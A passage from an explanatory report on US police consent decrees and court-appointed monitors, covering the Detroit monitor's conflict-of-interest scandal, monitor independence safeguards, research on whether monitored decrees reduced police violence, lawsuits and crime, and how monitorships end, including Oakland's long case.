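The parties also argue about the tests after work has begun. In April 2026 the city's lawyers sent Hickey 11 pages of objections covering nearly 40 paragraphs. Unlike the officials in Maricopa County, they gave examples of shifting standards. They wrote that Hickey's team had raised no objection to a two-hour refresher course for emergency dispatchers, then criticised it for lacking role-play. In one report the team had said that a staff survey "clearly demonstrated" the success of the department's efforts to tell officers about counselling and other support. According to the city, the team wrote in the next draft that success was hard to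 judge without reliable survey data.

The city is an interested party, and a monitor may have good reason to ask for more as the evidence improves. But a department cannot plan its work around a test that changes after it has submitted its evidence. Barge and colleagues advise monitors to write down the method for each review before they begin, including the questions and the sample size, and to let the parties comment on it. They also suggest showing the parties a draft of the results so they can correct errors.

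## Who keeps the monitor independent?

Written methods make a monitor's judgements easier to check, but a city and its residents still have to trust the person making them. An overseer is captured when it gradually comes to favour the interests of those it oversees, or its own interest in continuing. A monitor who grows close to a chief or a mayor may go easy on the department, while one who depends on the job may be slow to declare it finished. A safeguard against one danger can make the other worse. If a city could easily remove its monitor, for example, the monitor would have less reason to drag out the work but more reason to please the city.

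### The Detroit monitor and the mayor

In June 2003 Detroit and the Justice Department agreed to two consent decrees, one on force and arrests and the other on conditions in police holding cells. They jointly chose Sheryl Robinson Wood, a former federal prosecutor then known as Sheryl Robinson, to monitor both decrees with help from the consulting firm Kroll. Judge Julian Abele Cook heard testimony about her qualifications and appointed her that July. He also filed a notice that month disclosing that his son had worked for the U.S. Attorney's Office, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *U.S. v. City of Detroit, Michigan*.

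The decrees required a monitor with "an absence of bias, including any appearance of bias". Within months, Wood was secretly seeing Kwame Kilpatrick, the mayor of the city she was monitoring. The District of Columbia Court of Appeals' *In re Sheryl L. Robinson Wood* (2011) describes undisclosed personal communications from late 2003 through 2004 and intimate contact in early 2004. Kilpatrick later testified to a single night in a hotel. The two also went to dinner together, and their text messages continued until January 2005, according to the ABA Journal's *Venable Partner Resigns, Lost Monitor Job Due to Texts With Ex-Detroit Mayor*. Cook found that they also had "inappropriate discussions" about the lawsuit.

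Wood stayed in the post for more than four years after the texts stopped. The relationship came to light only because FBI agents read Kilpatrick's messages while investigating corruption in Detroit. The Detroit Free Press' *Filing details Kilpatrick testimony about affair with ex-cop monitor* recounts that the government passed the agents' findings to Cook. Wood resigned on 22 July 2009, six days after issuing her 23rd quarterly report.

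Accounts differ on whether Wood was forced to resign. Cook wrote that her conduct was "totally inconsistent" with the decrees, and the Detroit Free Press reported that he had forced her out. The appeals court in Washington, which disciplined her as a lawyer, wrote that Cook had not asked her to resign and believed she could continue. That court was approving a settlement between Wood and the bar's disciplinary lawyers, and its account is hard to reconcile with what Cook wrote.

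Cook suspended all monitoring on 24 July. He decided against an interim monitor but told the police to keep working on the decrees, according to an August order in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *USA v. Det City, et al* (2009). He also ordered the monitoring team to keep its records secure, and had the city and the Justice Department advertise for a successor. On 5 October, after Detroit had gone more than ten weeks without a monitor, he appointed Robert Warshaw.

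### The fees and the findings

Detroit asked Cook to make Wood and the firms she had worked for repay all $10,049,493 the city had spent on monitoring under her. The Justice Department supported repayment only of the share for Wood's own work, because there was no evidence that the firms knew about the relationship, according to the ABA Journal's *DOJ*.

Cook refused the city's request in December 2010 in *USA v. Det City, et al*, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. He explained that the city was really alleging a breach of contract, which belonged in a separate lawsuit. Hearing it in the police case would have meant going back over six years of work and putting the monitor on trial instead of the department. He also doubted that he could order repayment from people who were not parties to the case. The lawyers had cited rulings about bankruptcy examiners and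 special masters, but Cook thought a monitor's job was too different for those rulings to help.

The city separately sued to recover $10 million, and Wood's lawyer said she had "conscientiously fulfilled all of her duties", according to CBS News' *Detroit Files Suit To Recover $10M From Police Monitor*. In September 2011 the City Council agreed to settle with two of her former law firms for $350,000, about 3.5% of that amount. The claim against Wood was still pending a month later, according to 248lawyers' *Ex-Detroit police monitor disciplined over 'intimate contact' with Kilpatrick* (2011). Courts in Washington and New York publicly censured her, a milder penalty than suspension.

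The appeals court in Washington accepted that Wood's conduct had not harmed the monitoring. But this was part of the negotiated settlement, and Cook had declined to open the inquiry that could have tested it. The closest thing to a test was Warshaw's fresh assessment of the department. Wood's *Report of the Independent Monitor for the Detroit Police Department* (2009) found Detroit in compliance with 78 of 201 paragraphs, or 39%. Warshaw's first report put full compliance at 29% of 176 requirements. The figure rose to 44% and then 52% in his next two reports (Independent Monitor for the Detroit Police Department, *Third Quarterly Report of the New Independent Monitor for the Detroit Police*, 2010).

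The two monitors counted differently, which may explain the drop from 39% to 29%. Wood's 78 compliant paragraphs included 26 that needed only a written policy or a single action and generally stayed compliant once the city had met them. Without those 26, her figure would be 52 out of 175, or 30%. The comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that she inflated the overall score.

Wood's team also criticised the department harshly at times. After inspecting patrol cars in September 2008, it called their video system "useless". Until then the team had relied on the department's own statistics about the cameras, a mistake a monitor can make without any secret relationship. In 2009 an expert hired by the Justice Department also inspected the system and reported its "complete failure". A monitor who wanted to protect the mayor would have found it hard to hide a problem that the Justice Department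 could inspect for itself.

### A small market

WKAR's *Judge will size up new Detroit police monitor* (2009) says Warshaw had been police chief in Rochester, New York, and deputy US drug czar. Phoenix New Times reported that he was already monitoring the police in Detroit, Oakland and Niagara Falls, New York, when Judge Snow made him monitor in Maricopa County. He has held at least one such post without a break since October 2009.

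Eight of the ten people on Warshaw's Detroit team, including Warshaw, were retired chiefs or other senior law-enforcement officials. The decrees encouraged this by requiring the monitor to have experience in both law enforcement and corrections.

Experience helped Warshaw's team question a fall in Detroit's use-of-force figures. The annual count of force incidents, detainee injuries and allegations of force had dropped from 1,200 in 2007 to 568 in the year to October 2009. The monitors suspected that officers were not reporting force and warned that the data were unreliable. The department began checking arrest reports for unrecorded force, and in early 2010 the number of completed force reports rose by a third. A switch from paper to computer records in 2008 may explain part of the earlier fall, but the rise after the checks supports the monitors' suspicion.

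The conflicts of interest are easier to see in Minneapolis. Nearly 20 groups applied to monitor the city's police, and officials chose Effective Law Enforcement for All. One of its two leaders for the job, David Douglass, had been deputy monitor in New Orleans since 2013. The other, Michael Harrison, was the New Orleans police chief from 2014 to 2019 and then ran the Baltimore police, which was also under a decree. Douglass therefore spent about five years helping to assess a department led by his future colleague. These details come from *Minneapolis Police consent decrees*, an article by American Experiment, an advocacy group that opposes such decrees. The group does not claim that either man acted improperly in New Orleans. But a monitor who may later want to work with a chief has a reason to stay on good terms, and the public cannot tell whether that affects the monitor's judgement.

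Such overlaps are common in this field. Six of the nine people credited as authors or advisers on the toolkit by Barge and colleagues have worked as monitors, monitoring team members or compliance evaluators. Barge, who has worked on Seattle's monitoring team, is a partner in the same consulting firm as Kathleen O'Toole, a former Seattle police chief. Much of the official advice on monitoring therefore comes from people whose careers would be limited by stricter conflict-of-interest rules.

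The benefits of experience are better documented than the harm from these ties, and Warshaw's background did not make him lenient in Maricopa County. The need to win the next contract may influence monitors more than old friendships do. If a city has a say in choosing its monitor, candidates known for being strict may lose work. The Justice Department has the opposite influence, because it can reject candidates it thinks are too lenient.

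### Moving the target

Police unions and city officials often make the opposite complaint, that monitors keep adding demands so they can keep their jobs. PORAC writes that "the goal posts keep moving" and that departments "cannot challenge the monitor's findings". But departments can go to court, as Albuquerque did without success in 2017.

New Orleans made a more specific complaint in a 2022 court filing. American Experiment quotes the filing, in which the city complained of "ever-shifting goals" and described a spreadsheet of tasks hundreds of lines long. The city said new tasks appeared every week and many fell outside the decree. If so, it was right to object. But this was one side's account, and a decree this detailed would produce a long list anyway. The city wanted early release, but the decree lasted until November 2025.

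Detroit and Maricopa County both reached high compliance scores while serious problems from the original cases remained. When Detroit reached 91% compliance, Cook was concerned that the unmet paragraphs included some of the decrees' "most critical requirements", according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The police were still struggling to document and investigate their own use of force, a central issue since 2003. In Maricopa County, Warshaw reported 92% compliance, and Thomas Galvin, then chair of the county's governing board, asked, "When will this end?" But the remaining problems included possible bias in traffic stops, the subject of the original lawsuit, and slow misconduct investigations, the Arizona Globe reported.

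A judge can also prolong the work. In December 2013 Cook told Warshaw to visit Detroit more often to speed up compliance. Days later the city asked to suspend monitoring of provisions on force and arrests that it had met for at least two years. Cook refused in June 2014 because he saw no change in circumstances to justify revising the decree. The city's request seems reasonable, since it was paying to have finished work rechecked, and the Justice Department's 2021 rules now favour dropping sections that a department has mastered. In August 2014 the city and the Justice Department jointly asked a new judge, Avery Cohn, to end the decree at 90% compliance, and he agreed 17 days later.

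None of these rulings examined a monitor's instructions line by line, as assessing New Orleans' complaint would require. Judges who rely on their monitors for information are also not a fully independent check. The changes that Chicago's lawyers documented in the monitor's tests look real, but poor planning could explain them as easily as a wish to keep the job.

### Which safeguards work

Court appointment has the best evidence for keeping a monitor independent. Sheriff Arpaio could not dismiss the monitor, Warshaw, for finding hidden hard drives, and Albuquerque could not drop its monitor after secretly recording him. But a judge can deal only with problems that someone brings to the court, and in Detroit the problem came to light only through an unrelated FBI investigation.

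Joint selection and court vetting help keep one side from choosing a friend. In Maricopa County, each side nominated three candidates. Snow researched and interviewed candidates himself, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona's *Order Appointing Monitor*. He passed over Arpaio's first choice, the former New York police commissioner Howard Safir. We cannot know how Safir would have done the job, but Arpaio did not choose who would inspect his office. Detroit also had joint selection and a court hearing, but vetting cannot detect a relationship that begins after the appointment.

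Open applications widen the choice of monitor in principle, but in Minneapolis the job still went to two people with long experience of consent decrees. In 2009, Detroit gave applicants only 14 days to respond, which favoured people who already had a team ready.

Disclosure rules work best for things that other people can check, such as past employers and investments. PORAC wants monitors to declare all related financial interests before they start, but this would not have revealed Wood's relationship with Kilpatrick, which was not financial and began later. A running log of private contacts with city officials would have been more likely to reveal it. A dishonest monitor could leave contacts out, but each omission would be a clear violation. The monitor's contract could also say that anyone who hides a conflict forfeits their fees. In Detroit, the city had to argue that the decrees and the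 team's promises created an "implicit" duty to stay neutral.

Fixed terms could plausibly keep a monitor from growing too comfortable, but they would not have prevented the Detroit scandal. The texts reportedly ended within 18 months of Wood's appointment, before even a two-year term would have expired. Warshaw's work on unreported force suggests that a new monitor does bring a fresh look. But replacing Wood also had drawbacks, since it left a gap in monitoring and changed how the city was scored.

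The 2021 limit on multiple posts would have stopped Warshaw from leading several teams at once if it had existed then and applied to his cases. It should give monitors more time for each city and bring new people into the field. However, there is no clear evidence that Warshaw's duties in one city harmed his work in another.

PORAC also wants monitors to have regular performance reviews and to be removed for inefficiency, bias or a profit motive. It cites a texting scandal involving Seattle's monitors and says Cleveland's monitor resigned after scandals and billing irregularities, but it details neither case. Reviews could catch careless billing or late reports, though they probably would not have exposed Wood. PORAC wants the Attorney General to set up the removal process, which would give one party to the case influence over the monitor. The judge could run the reviews instead.

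Bans on later employment are the least tested of these safeguards. A broad ban would exclude many of the field's few experienced people. A narrower ban could require monitors to wait several years after their work ends before going into business with the leaders of a department they assessed. That would have delayed a partnership like the one between Douglass and Harrison, while leaving both free to work with other people.

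## Did policing improve under monitors?

A monitor can be honest and thorough without changing how officers treat people. To measure a monitor's effect, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without one, and they have few departments to study. The Justice Department has reached about 46 agreements since 1997, with departments it chose because they were in trouble. Reform also seldom starts on a single date. A scandal, an investigation, a new chief, a decree and a monitor may all come within a few years, while crime rises or falls nationwide.

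### What a before-and-after comparison can show

Suppose a police department kills about ten people in a typical year. The count varies by chance, and one year it reaches fourteen. Federal investigators step in because of the bad year, and the following year the count returns to ten. In a before-and-after comparison, the investigators would appear to have reduced killings by 29%, even if nothing in the department had changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It is a constant risk in evaluating police oversight because the Justice Department tends to step in when a department is at its worst.

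Comparing the department with others removes some of that risk. If lawsuits fall by 30% in cities with decrees and by 15% in similar cities without them, the estimated effect of the decrees is the 15-point gap. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the decrees, so researchers check whether their trends were parallel in earlier years. A related method, synthetic control, compares the city under study with a weighted average of other cities that matches its past record. Neither method can separate the effect of a reform from that of a scandal that hits the city at the same time.

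Simple before-and-after figures are still useful because they can show whether anything improved, and sometimes that an improvement began too early for the decree to have caused it.

### Police killings

The most direct evidence on monitors comes from Goh (2020), which followed more than 900 police departments from 2000 to 2016, 36 of which had some form of federal intervention. Official counts probably miss about half the people American police kill, so Goh used Fatal Encounters, an independent database built from press reports, records requests and volunteers' research. It includes deaths in police chases as well as shootings.

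| Federal action | Change in deaths |
|---|---|
| Investigation | Down 27% |
| Consent decree without a court-appointed monitor | No significant change |
| Consent decree with a court-appointed monitor | Down 29% |
| Letter recommending changes, with no legal force | Up 85% |

On these figures, a decree saves lives only when it comes with a monitor. But the estimate for monitors is fragile, according to the Manhattan Institute's *Is the Chicago Consent Decree Working?*. It depends partly on New York, whose police had a monitor but no consent decree. Without New York, the estimated fall in killings is about as large but no longer statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain it. Some signs also suggest that killings were already falling in these departments before their monitors arrived. The Manhattan Institute is a conservative think tank that doubts the value of decrees, but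 these objections are statistical and don't depend on that view.

The result for letters is another reason for caution. Goh suggests that departments may see a letter as a minor penalty and carry on as before. That could explain why killings did not fall, but it is hard to see how a list of recommendations could cause an 85% rise. More likely, the departments that received letters were already getting worse for other reasons. Similar differences between departments could also explain some or all of the 29% fall.

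### Other uses of force

Officers use lesser force far more often than they kill, so changes in its use are easier to detect. The best-known success is Los Angeles, whose decree began in 2001 after a corruption scandal in the police department's Rampart division. *Policing Los Angeles Under a Consent Decree* (Stone, Foglesong and Cole, 2009) found that the use of serious force had fallen every year since 2004. Enforcement activity rose over the same period, so the decline did not come from officers doing less.

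Stone and colleagues at Harvard drew on police data, surveys of residents, officers and recently arrested people, focus groups, and their own observations of officers at work. They had unusually good access, but the department had a stake in the findings. The police chief, William Bratton, had asked for the study, and a foundation that supports the department had paid for it, according to Police Magazine's *Report Shows Gains by LAPD* (2009). NBC Los Angeles' *Study LAPD Capable of Improving* reported that police officials hoped to use the study the next month to persuade a judge to end the decree.

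The study had no comparison group either. It is good evidence that the Los Angeles police changed while under a decree, but because Bratton ran the department for most of that time, the study cannot separate his influence from the monitor's.

Other departments improved less. Joshua Chanin, a public affairs scholar at San Diego State University, examined five decrees. According to the Manhattan Institute's summary of his results, use of force, police shootings and allegations against officers all declined in Los Angeles and Cincinnati. Use of force and complaints stayed flat in Washington, D.C., and Prince George's County, Maryland, and Pittsburgh also showed no appreciable gain. Two successes in five is a poor record for a remedy this expensive, though the sample is too small to give a reliable success rate.

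Chicago's early figures were discouraging too. Police killings there began to fall around 2015, four years before the decree took effect, and then changed little. Reports of force averaged 381 a month before the decree and 337 after it, a drop of about 12%. But the average rose to 416 in 2019, the decree's first year. It fell only in 2020, when the pandemic sharply reduced stops and arrests, so officers had fewer occasions to use force.

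Complaints in Chicago rose from 80 or 90 a week shortly before the decree to just over 100 after it. The rise may reflect more reporting rather than worse behavior by officers. The city had replaced its complaints agency after criticism that the old one was too friendly to officers, and the decree called for more reporting to the new one.

The Manhattan Institute concedes that it has no comparison group, but argues that what matters is whether the promised improvements arrived. Residents are entitled to judge the decree that way, but this test does not settle whether the monitor helped, because things might have become worse without one. The figures also end in early 2023, and as late as June 2022 Chicago was in full compliance with only 23 of the 503 decree paragraphs then under review. They show that signing a decree and hiring a monitor did little by themselves in the first four years,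 but they cannot show what a department would achieve by carrying out its decree.

Critics on the left make a similar argument about Seattle. Truthout's *DOJ Intervention Didn't Stop Seattle's Police Violence* says the city's police killed more people during the decree years and were responsible for one in ten homicides there between 2013 and 2019. Rosenthal (2021), however, drew on interviews, court filings and public reports in *The Seattle Consent Decree* and concluded that the decree had substantively reformed how Seattle's officers used force and stopped people, and how the department investigated force.

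Both accounts can be true. Killings are a tiny share of all uses of force, and a single city has so few each year that a few incidents can reverse the trend. Rosenthal's interviews cover much more of what changed, but his interviewees could not know what Seattle would have done without a decree.

Police use of force fell in some departments under monitors, most clearly in Los Angeles and Cincinnati. The average effect across all monitored departments could be a substantial reduction or no change.

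### What Newark's audits measured

Monitors' reports may offer better evidence because monitors examine thousands of individual incidents. *Final Report of the Independent Monitor of the Newark Police Division* (Harvey, 2025) describes nine years of this work in New Jersey's largest city. Peter Harvey, a former state attorney general, became monitor in 2016, after the Justice Department found unlawful stops and arrests, excessive force, theft by officers and retaliation against people for exercising their right to free speech.

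Harvey's team spent the first three years on policies and training and began its audits only in 2019. That order made sense for the reform, but it left no audit of officers' behavior in 2016 to compare with the later ones. A high score in 2022, for example, would show that officers were following the rules but not how much they had improved.

The audits were well designed. For each incident, the team judged whether the officers had acted lawfully and within policy separately from whether they had completed the paperwork, so a reader can tell an unlawful search from a lawful one with a missing form. For two of the force audits, the team reviewed every incident in the period instead of a sample. An area generally passed after two consecutive audits in which at least 95% of cases complied.

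Harvey could not finish his planned audits. In autumn 2024 he told the city and the Justice Department that he planned third audits of searches and arrests, third and fourth audits of biased policing, a second audit of supervision, and the first two audits of internal affairs, the unit that investigates officers. The parties agreed to only two "streamlined reviews", of supervision and internal affairs, and the judge approved. They also declined an audit of the police department's data systems, which include software meant to flag officers whose records suggest problems. Two of the 16 new policies, on complaints and discipline, had not taken effect because of litigation.

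Evidence from outside the monitoring team is more encouraging about the number of stops. A study by Vijay Chillar, which the Manhattan Institute also reviews, found that Newark's decree significantly reduced police stops of Black and Hispanic residents. The Justice Department had objected to stops without legal grounds, so a large fall probably spared many people an unlawful stop. But a count of stops cannot show which were lawful, and the monitor's audits are better evidence on that.

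### Civil rights lawsuits

A federal law known as Section 1983 lets people sue officers who violate their constitutional rights. In *Police Consent Decrees and Section 1983 Civil Rights Litigation* (2017), Zachary Powell, Michele Bisaccia Meitl and John Worrall counted these suits in 23 places that came under federal oversight, including Los Angeles, Detroit and New Orleans. Because the consent decrees began in different years, the researchers could compare places already under a decree with places that did not have one yet. This is better than comparing troubled departments with ordinary ones, because the Justice Department eventually intervened in all 23.

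The Manhattan Institute reports that lawsuits fell by 23% to 43%, depending on the statistical model. Improving Police's *Federal Consent Decrees* (2017), a blog post drawing on press coverage, gives an average maximum reduction of 36%, usually reached while the decree was in effect. Powell and colleagues wrote more cautiously that decrees "may contribute to a modest reduction". For departments that had completed their decrees by 2008, their estimate was about as large but not statistically significant. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance warns in its summary of the study that the benefit may not last.

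Lawsuits are an imperfect measure of misconduct. Victims often sue a year or more after the incident, and may do so only if they find a lawyer who thinks the case will pay. A scandal may bring a burst of suits shortly before a decree, and the later return to normal would look like reform. But a published federal finding of misconduct may encourage more victims to sue, which would hide a real improvement.

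Even so, the evidence of improvement is stronger for lawsuits than for killings, because the comparison is fairer and the estimated effect was in the same direction in every model. This evidence doesn't cover the size of payouts, which have stayed high in Chicago.

### Crime

Critics worry that officers under scrutiny will make fewer stops and arrests, a response known as de-policing, and that crime will rise as a result. *De-Policing* (Rushin and Edwards, 2017) used difference-in-differences to compare every department then subject to federal reform with unaffected ones. It found a statistically significant increase in some crime rates, concentrated in the first years after the federal government intervened and fading over time.

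Opponents of decrees emphasized the first half of that result. PJ Media's *Cities That Sign DOJ Consent Decrees See Big Increase in Violent Crime* (2021) mentioned only the increase in its headline, though its text reported Stephen Rushin's description of a temporary rise followed by a steady drop.

Edwards and Rushin have since revised their conclusion. *De-Policing* (2025) used updated methods and a much larger dataset and found no evidence of de-policing. Years after federal intervention, crime had fallen in the affected cities relative to the comparison group. The later result deserves more weight because it uses more data and Edwards and Rushin had no obvious reason to overturn their own finding. Chanin and Brittany Sheats had earlier found no significant change in arrest rates after investigations, findings or settlements, which also counts against de-policing as a general rule.

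Investigations that follow a "viral" incident of police violence may be an important exception. In 2020 the economists Tanaya Devi and Roland Fryer compared cities under investigation with synthetic controls. In most cases, crime fell after an investigation began, but it rose steeply where a viral incident had come first. They estimated that Chicago's homicide rate rose by 14.4 per 100,000 residents above what it would otherwise have been, and they blamed a sudden drop in police activity. The Manhattan Institute, where Fryer is a fellow, relies on this estimate to argue that the process leading to Chicago's decree made crime worse.

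Homicides in Chicago rose from 423 in 2014 to 762 in 2016, according to *Understanding Recent Spikes and Longer Trends in American Murders*, an article in the Columbia Law Review. The cause is harder to establish. On 24 November 2015, after a long legal fight, the city released a video of an officer killing Laquan McDonald, a 17-year-old. Protests followed, and the Justice Department opened its investigation on 7 December. Because the video's release and the start of the investigation were only 13 days apart, no statistical method can cleanly separate their effects.

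Chicago's police had also signed an agreement with the American Civil Liberties Union that August limiting street stops, and at least one analysis attributes the increase in homicides to that agreement. Chicago's monitor cannot have caused any of this, because the decree did not take effect until March 2019.

Bocar Ba and Roman Rivera argued in 2024 that earlier research had confused the effects of oversight with those of public outrage. According to *What Does Federal Oversight Do to Policing and Public Safety?* (Campbell 2025), they found that oversight without outrage reduced misconduct but did not change the amount of policing or crime.

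Romaine Campbell, an economist at Cornell University, studied this question in Seattle, where a federal investigation ran from March to December 2011 without great public anger. Campbell compared neighbourhoods within Seattle and also compared the city with others. During the investigation, officers made 24% fewer stops on their own initiative. Serious crime did not detectably change, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 2% or 3%. Campbell also checked emergency calls and fatal car crashes, which do not depend on officers choosing to record a crime, and again found no harm.

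The kinds of stops that officers gave up probably explain this. Traffic and suspicious-activity stops made up 55% of stops before the investigation but more than 90% of the decline. Officers seem to have given up the stops that did least to prevent crime. Stops also fell most in minority neighbourhoods, and the stops given up there appear to have been less likely to lead to an arrest.

### Crime in four cities

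PORAC, which represents police officers in California, presents much worse figures. It compares average crime in the three years before a decree with the average for the three years after, leaving out the year the decree began.

| City | Years before and after | Violent crime | Property crime | Violent crimes solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 2009–11 and 2013–15 | +6.9% | +12.6% | +3.1% |
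| New Orleans | 2010–12 and 2014–16 | +29.4% | +14.5% | −13% |
| Albuquerque | 2011–13 and 2015–17 | +34.4% | +22.5% | −22% |
| Cleveland | 2012–14 and 2016–18 | +9.2% | −21.0% | −38.2% |

PORAC says officers made fewer stops and arrests because of the decrees and that crime rose as a result. But it gives no figures on stops or arrests and uses no comparison cities. In its press release, PORAC also misreports the largest increase. It says violent crime in Albuquerque rose 34.4% in 2014 alone, a year its own comparison leaves out.

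*Comey, Trump, and the Puzzling Pattern of Crime in 2015 and Beyond*, another Columbia Law Review article, notes that the national murder rate in 2014 was the lowest since 1957. *Did de-policing cause the increase in homicide rates?* (Rosenfeld and Wallman, 2019) reports that the rate then rose abruptly in 2015. All the "after" years for Albuquerque and Cleveland, and two of the three for New Orleans, are 2015 or later, so homicide would probably have risen somewhat in those cities even without a decree.

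This check is not enough to dismiss PORAC's numbers, though. Homicides are a small share of violent crime, and Pyrooz and colleagues (2016) found no systematic change in overall violent crime across 81 large cities in the year after August 2014, although robbery rose. National trends can hardly explain a 34% increase in Albuquerque. They explain even less in Seattle, where most of the years compared came before the national rise in homicide.

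The comparison has other, more serious weaknesses. PORAC chose four cities out of dozens with agreements, and the results vary widely even among those four. Violent crime barely changed in some and rose sharply in others, while property crime in Cleveland fell by a fifth. Local causes could explain these differences better than the presence of a decree, since all four cities had one. Seattle's "before" period includes 2011, when federal investigators were already at work and officers had cut back their stops.

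The fall in crimes solved deserves its own study, since residents are harmed when fewer violent offenders are arrested. PORAC also blames decrees for pushing officers out, saying that New Orleans lost 26.6% of its force between 2019 and 2023 and that response times rose from 51 minutes to 146 as a result. But that period began six years into the decree and included the pandemic. Still, more than 300 officers had left in the decree's first two years, so the decree may have contributed, though only a comparison with similar cities could show how much.

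PORAC is also wrong to imply that nobody has seriously tested decrees. It says there has been "no comprehensive evaluation", which is true in the sense that no single study covers every outcome. But it cites none of the multi-city studies by Powell, Goh, Devi, Rushin and their co-authors. The broadest and most recent of these does not support the claim that federal oversight generally raises crime. The risk of a rise in crime seems greatest when an investigation opens amid public fury, and the fury may then contribute more to the rise than the investigation does.

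### Public trust

In 2009, 83% of Los Angeles residents told Stone and colleagues that the police were doing a good or excellent job. Public opinion had improved over the period, and about two-thirds of officers thought their department was better than three years earlier, Police1 reported. Crime in the city had also fallen, as it had across much of the country, and people tend to think better of the police when they feel safer.

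Early in Chicago's decree, a survey in late 2019 and early 2020 found that only 32% of residents were confident that police reforms would have a lasting and positive effect, while 33% were doubtful. Black residents were by far the most pessimistic. In a separate survey, analysed by the Manhattan Institute, residents' average trust in the police on a scale of 1 to 10 was 5.8 before the decree and 5.9 after it took effect. Their sense of safety fell from 6.1 to 5.6.

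Trust varied far more in the monitor's own surveys, falling by almost half between 2020 and 2022 before mostly recovering. In May 2020, between the first two of those surveys, a Minneapolis officer murdered George Floyd, which set off protests nationwide. Neither series suggests that the decree had raised trust, but events elsewhere could easily have hidden its effect in those years.

Naka (2024), in *Examining the Effectiveness of Consent Decrees In Relation to Police Accountability*, suggests one reason residents might not give a decree much credit. Naka argues that decrees fail to make police accountable because cities remain secretive and give the public too small a role in reform. PORAC cites this as the finding of "researchers", but Naka calls the argument preliminary and bases it on two decrees, in Pittsburgh and Ferguson. The point about public participation is plausible, but two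 cases cannot show that decrees in general are ineffective.

The Los Angeles police were popular by the end of their long decree, but no study with a sound comparison group has shown that decrees or monitors raise public trust.

### Investigation, decree or monitor?

Researchers usually date reform from the start of the decree, and a monitor normally begins work at about the same time. The fall in lawsuits that Powell and colleagues found is therefore the combined effect of new rules, a judge who can enforce them and a monitor who checks them. A city that hired only a monitor might not get the same benefit.

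Seattle shows most clearly what an investigation does on its own, because its consent decree did not begin until July 2012, more than six months after the investigation ended. Officers made fewer stops during the investigation, although nobody had ordered them to change anything. According to Campbell, they also wrote arrest reports that were 42 words (26%) longer, perhaps to protect themselves from criticism. Stops recovered after the investigation, but stayed below their earlier level in minority neighbourhoods. A study that compared the decree years with 2011 might have found a rise in stops and missed the earlier fall.

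The same problem affects how people judge monitors. Monitors hope to see better paperwork and fewer doubtful stops, but Seattle officers began making both changes before the city had a monitor. Some of what a monitor finds in the first year may be the department's reaction to the investigators.

Goh comes closest to separating the stages, and the contrast between decrees with and without monitors is the best statistical evidence that monitors add to the effect of a decree. But the two groups of cases also differ in other ways. A department without a monitor may have had a smaller problem, a weaker agreement or a less attentive judge, any of which could affect how much it changed.

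A convincing test would choose at random which of a group of similar decrees get monitors, or stagger the dates of appointment. Nobody has run one, because judges appoint monitors to suit each case. It is reasonable to expect a monitor to help, because officers have less reason to follow a rule when nobody checks. But it remains unproven that monitors themselves improve policing, whereas Campbell's evidence that an investigation can change officers' behaviour within months is fairly strong.

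## How do monitorships end, and what lasts afterwards?

A monitorship normally ends when a judge finds that the department has complied with its decree for long enough. *Can Federal Intervention Bring Lasting Improvement in Local Policing* (Davis, Henderson and Ortiz, 2005) found that early federal agreements usually required one to three years of substantial compliance. *Examining the Sustainability of Pattern or Practice Police Misconduct Reform* (Chanin, 2015) gives the typical test as 95% compliance for at least two years.

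### The ordinary way out

When a city thinks it qualifies, it files a motion to end the decree, often jointly with whoever sued it. The monitor's latest report is usually the main evidence. The judge holds a hearing, questions both sides and the monitor, and decides. A city that has not met every requirement can still ask for release under Rule 60(b)(5) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which lets a judge lift an order that is "no longer equitable". In *Horne v. Flores* (2009), a case about Arizona's schools, the Supreme Court told judges to hand control back promptly once a lasting remedy is in place.

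Monitors have some discretion in applying the 95% test. Pittsburgh's monitor refused to pass the city's complaints office when 15 of 55 completed cases (27%) fell short. In Washington, D.C., the police were completing 86% to 91% of their use-of-force reports in 2008. The monitor noted that this was below the threshold but called it "quite high", and the agreement ended in June of that year.

A department can also leave oversight in stages. Pittsburgh's police left their decree in September 2002, but the complaints office stayed under it because the city had been slow to hire investigators and had a large backlog. On 14 May 2024, Newark and the Justice Department asked the judge to end the sections of the city's decree on training, community engagement, street stops, and property and evidence. The judge agreed three days later, as Harvey recounts, and the other sections stayed in force. Los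 Angeles moved to a transition agreement in 2009, under which the judge could order federal oversight to continue until the police had dealt with the remaining issues.

The risk of partial release is that a section may slip after the monitor has stopped looking at it.

### Planned and actual length

Five years is the usual plan, and many departments take much longer.

| Department | Planned | Actual |
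|---|---|---|
| Cincinnati | 5 years | 5 years |
| Pittsburgh (police only) | At least 5 years | 5 years 5 months |
| Newark | 5 years, with a possible 2 more | 9 years 4 months to the monitor's final report |
| Oakland | 5 years, with a possible 2 more | 23 years 8 months |

Rosenthal gives dates for eight cases that had finished by 2021. They lasted between five and eleven years, with a median of six and a half. This median understates the usual length because the slowest cases were still open. Albuquerque, New Orleans and Seattle left federal oversight in 2025 after ten to thirteen years.

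Some delays have nothing to do with the police or the monitor. Newark's decree was due to expire in 2021, but the pandemic delayed the reforms and the audits, and the parties extended it more than once. In Oakland, the longest case, the city caused much of the delay, although critics often blame long cases on the monitor's fees.

### Oakland, 2000 to 2026

In 2000 a rookie Oakland officer reported four colleagues, known as the Riders, for beating people in a mostly Black part of the city, planting evidence and falsifying reports. Prosecutors charged all four but won no convictions, and one fled. That December several residents sued the city, and the case grew to include 119 plaintiffs. They settled with the city in early 2003 after about 18 months of negotiation. Besides paying damages, the city promised 51 reforms, called tasks, in areas such as internal investigations, discipline, supervision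 and the reporting of force. The parties meant to finish the tasks within five years, with a possible two-year extension, according to *Allen, et al v. City of Oakland, et al* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California).

Oakland's settlement expired in January 2010 with the work unfinished. The parties signed a new agreement, and a second monitoring team led by Robert Warshaw took over. By September 2011 both sides acknowledged that progress had stopped, and Warshaw blamed the city for not taking the case seriously. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Allen v. City of Oakland* traces this history up to 2022.

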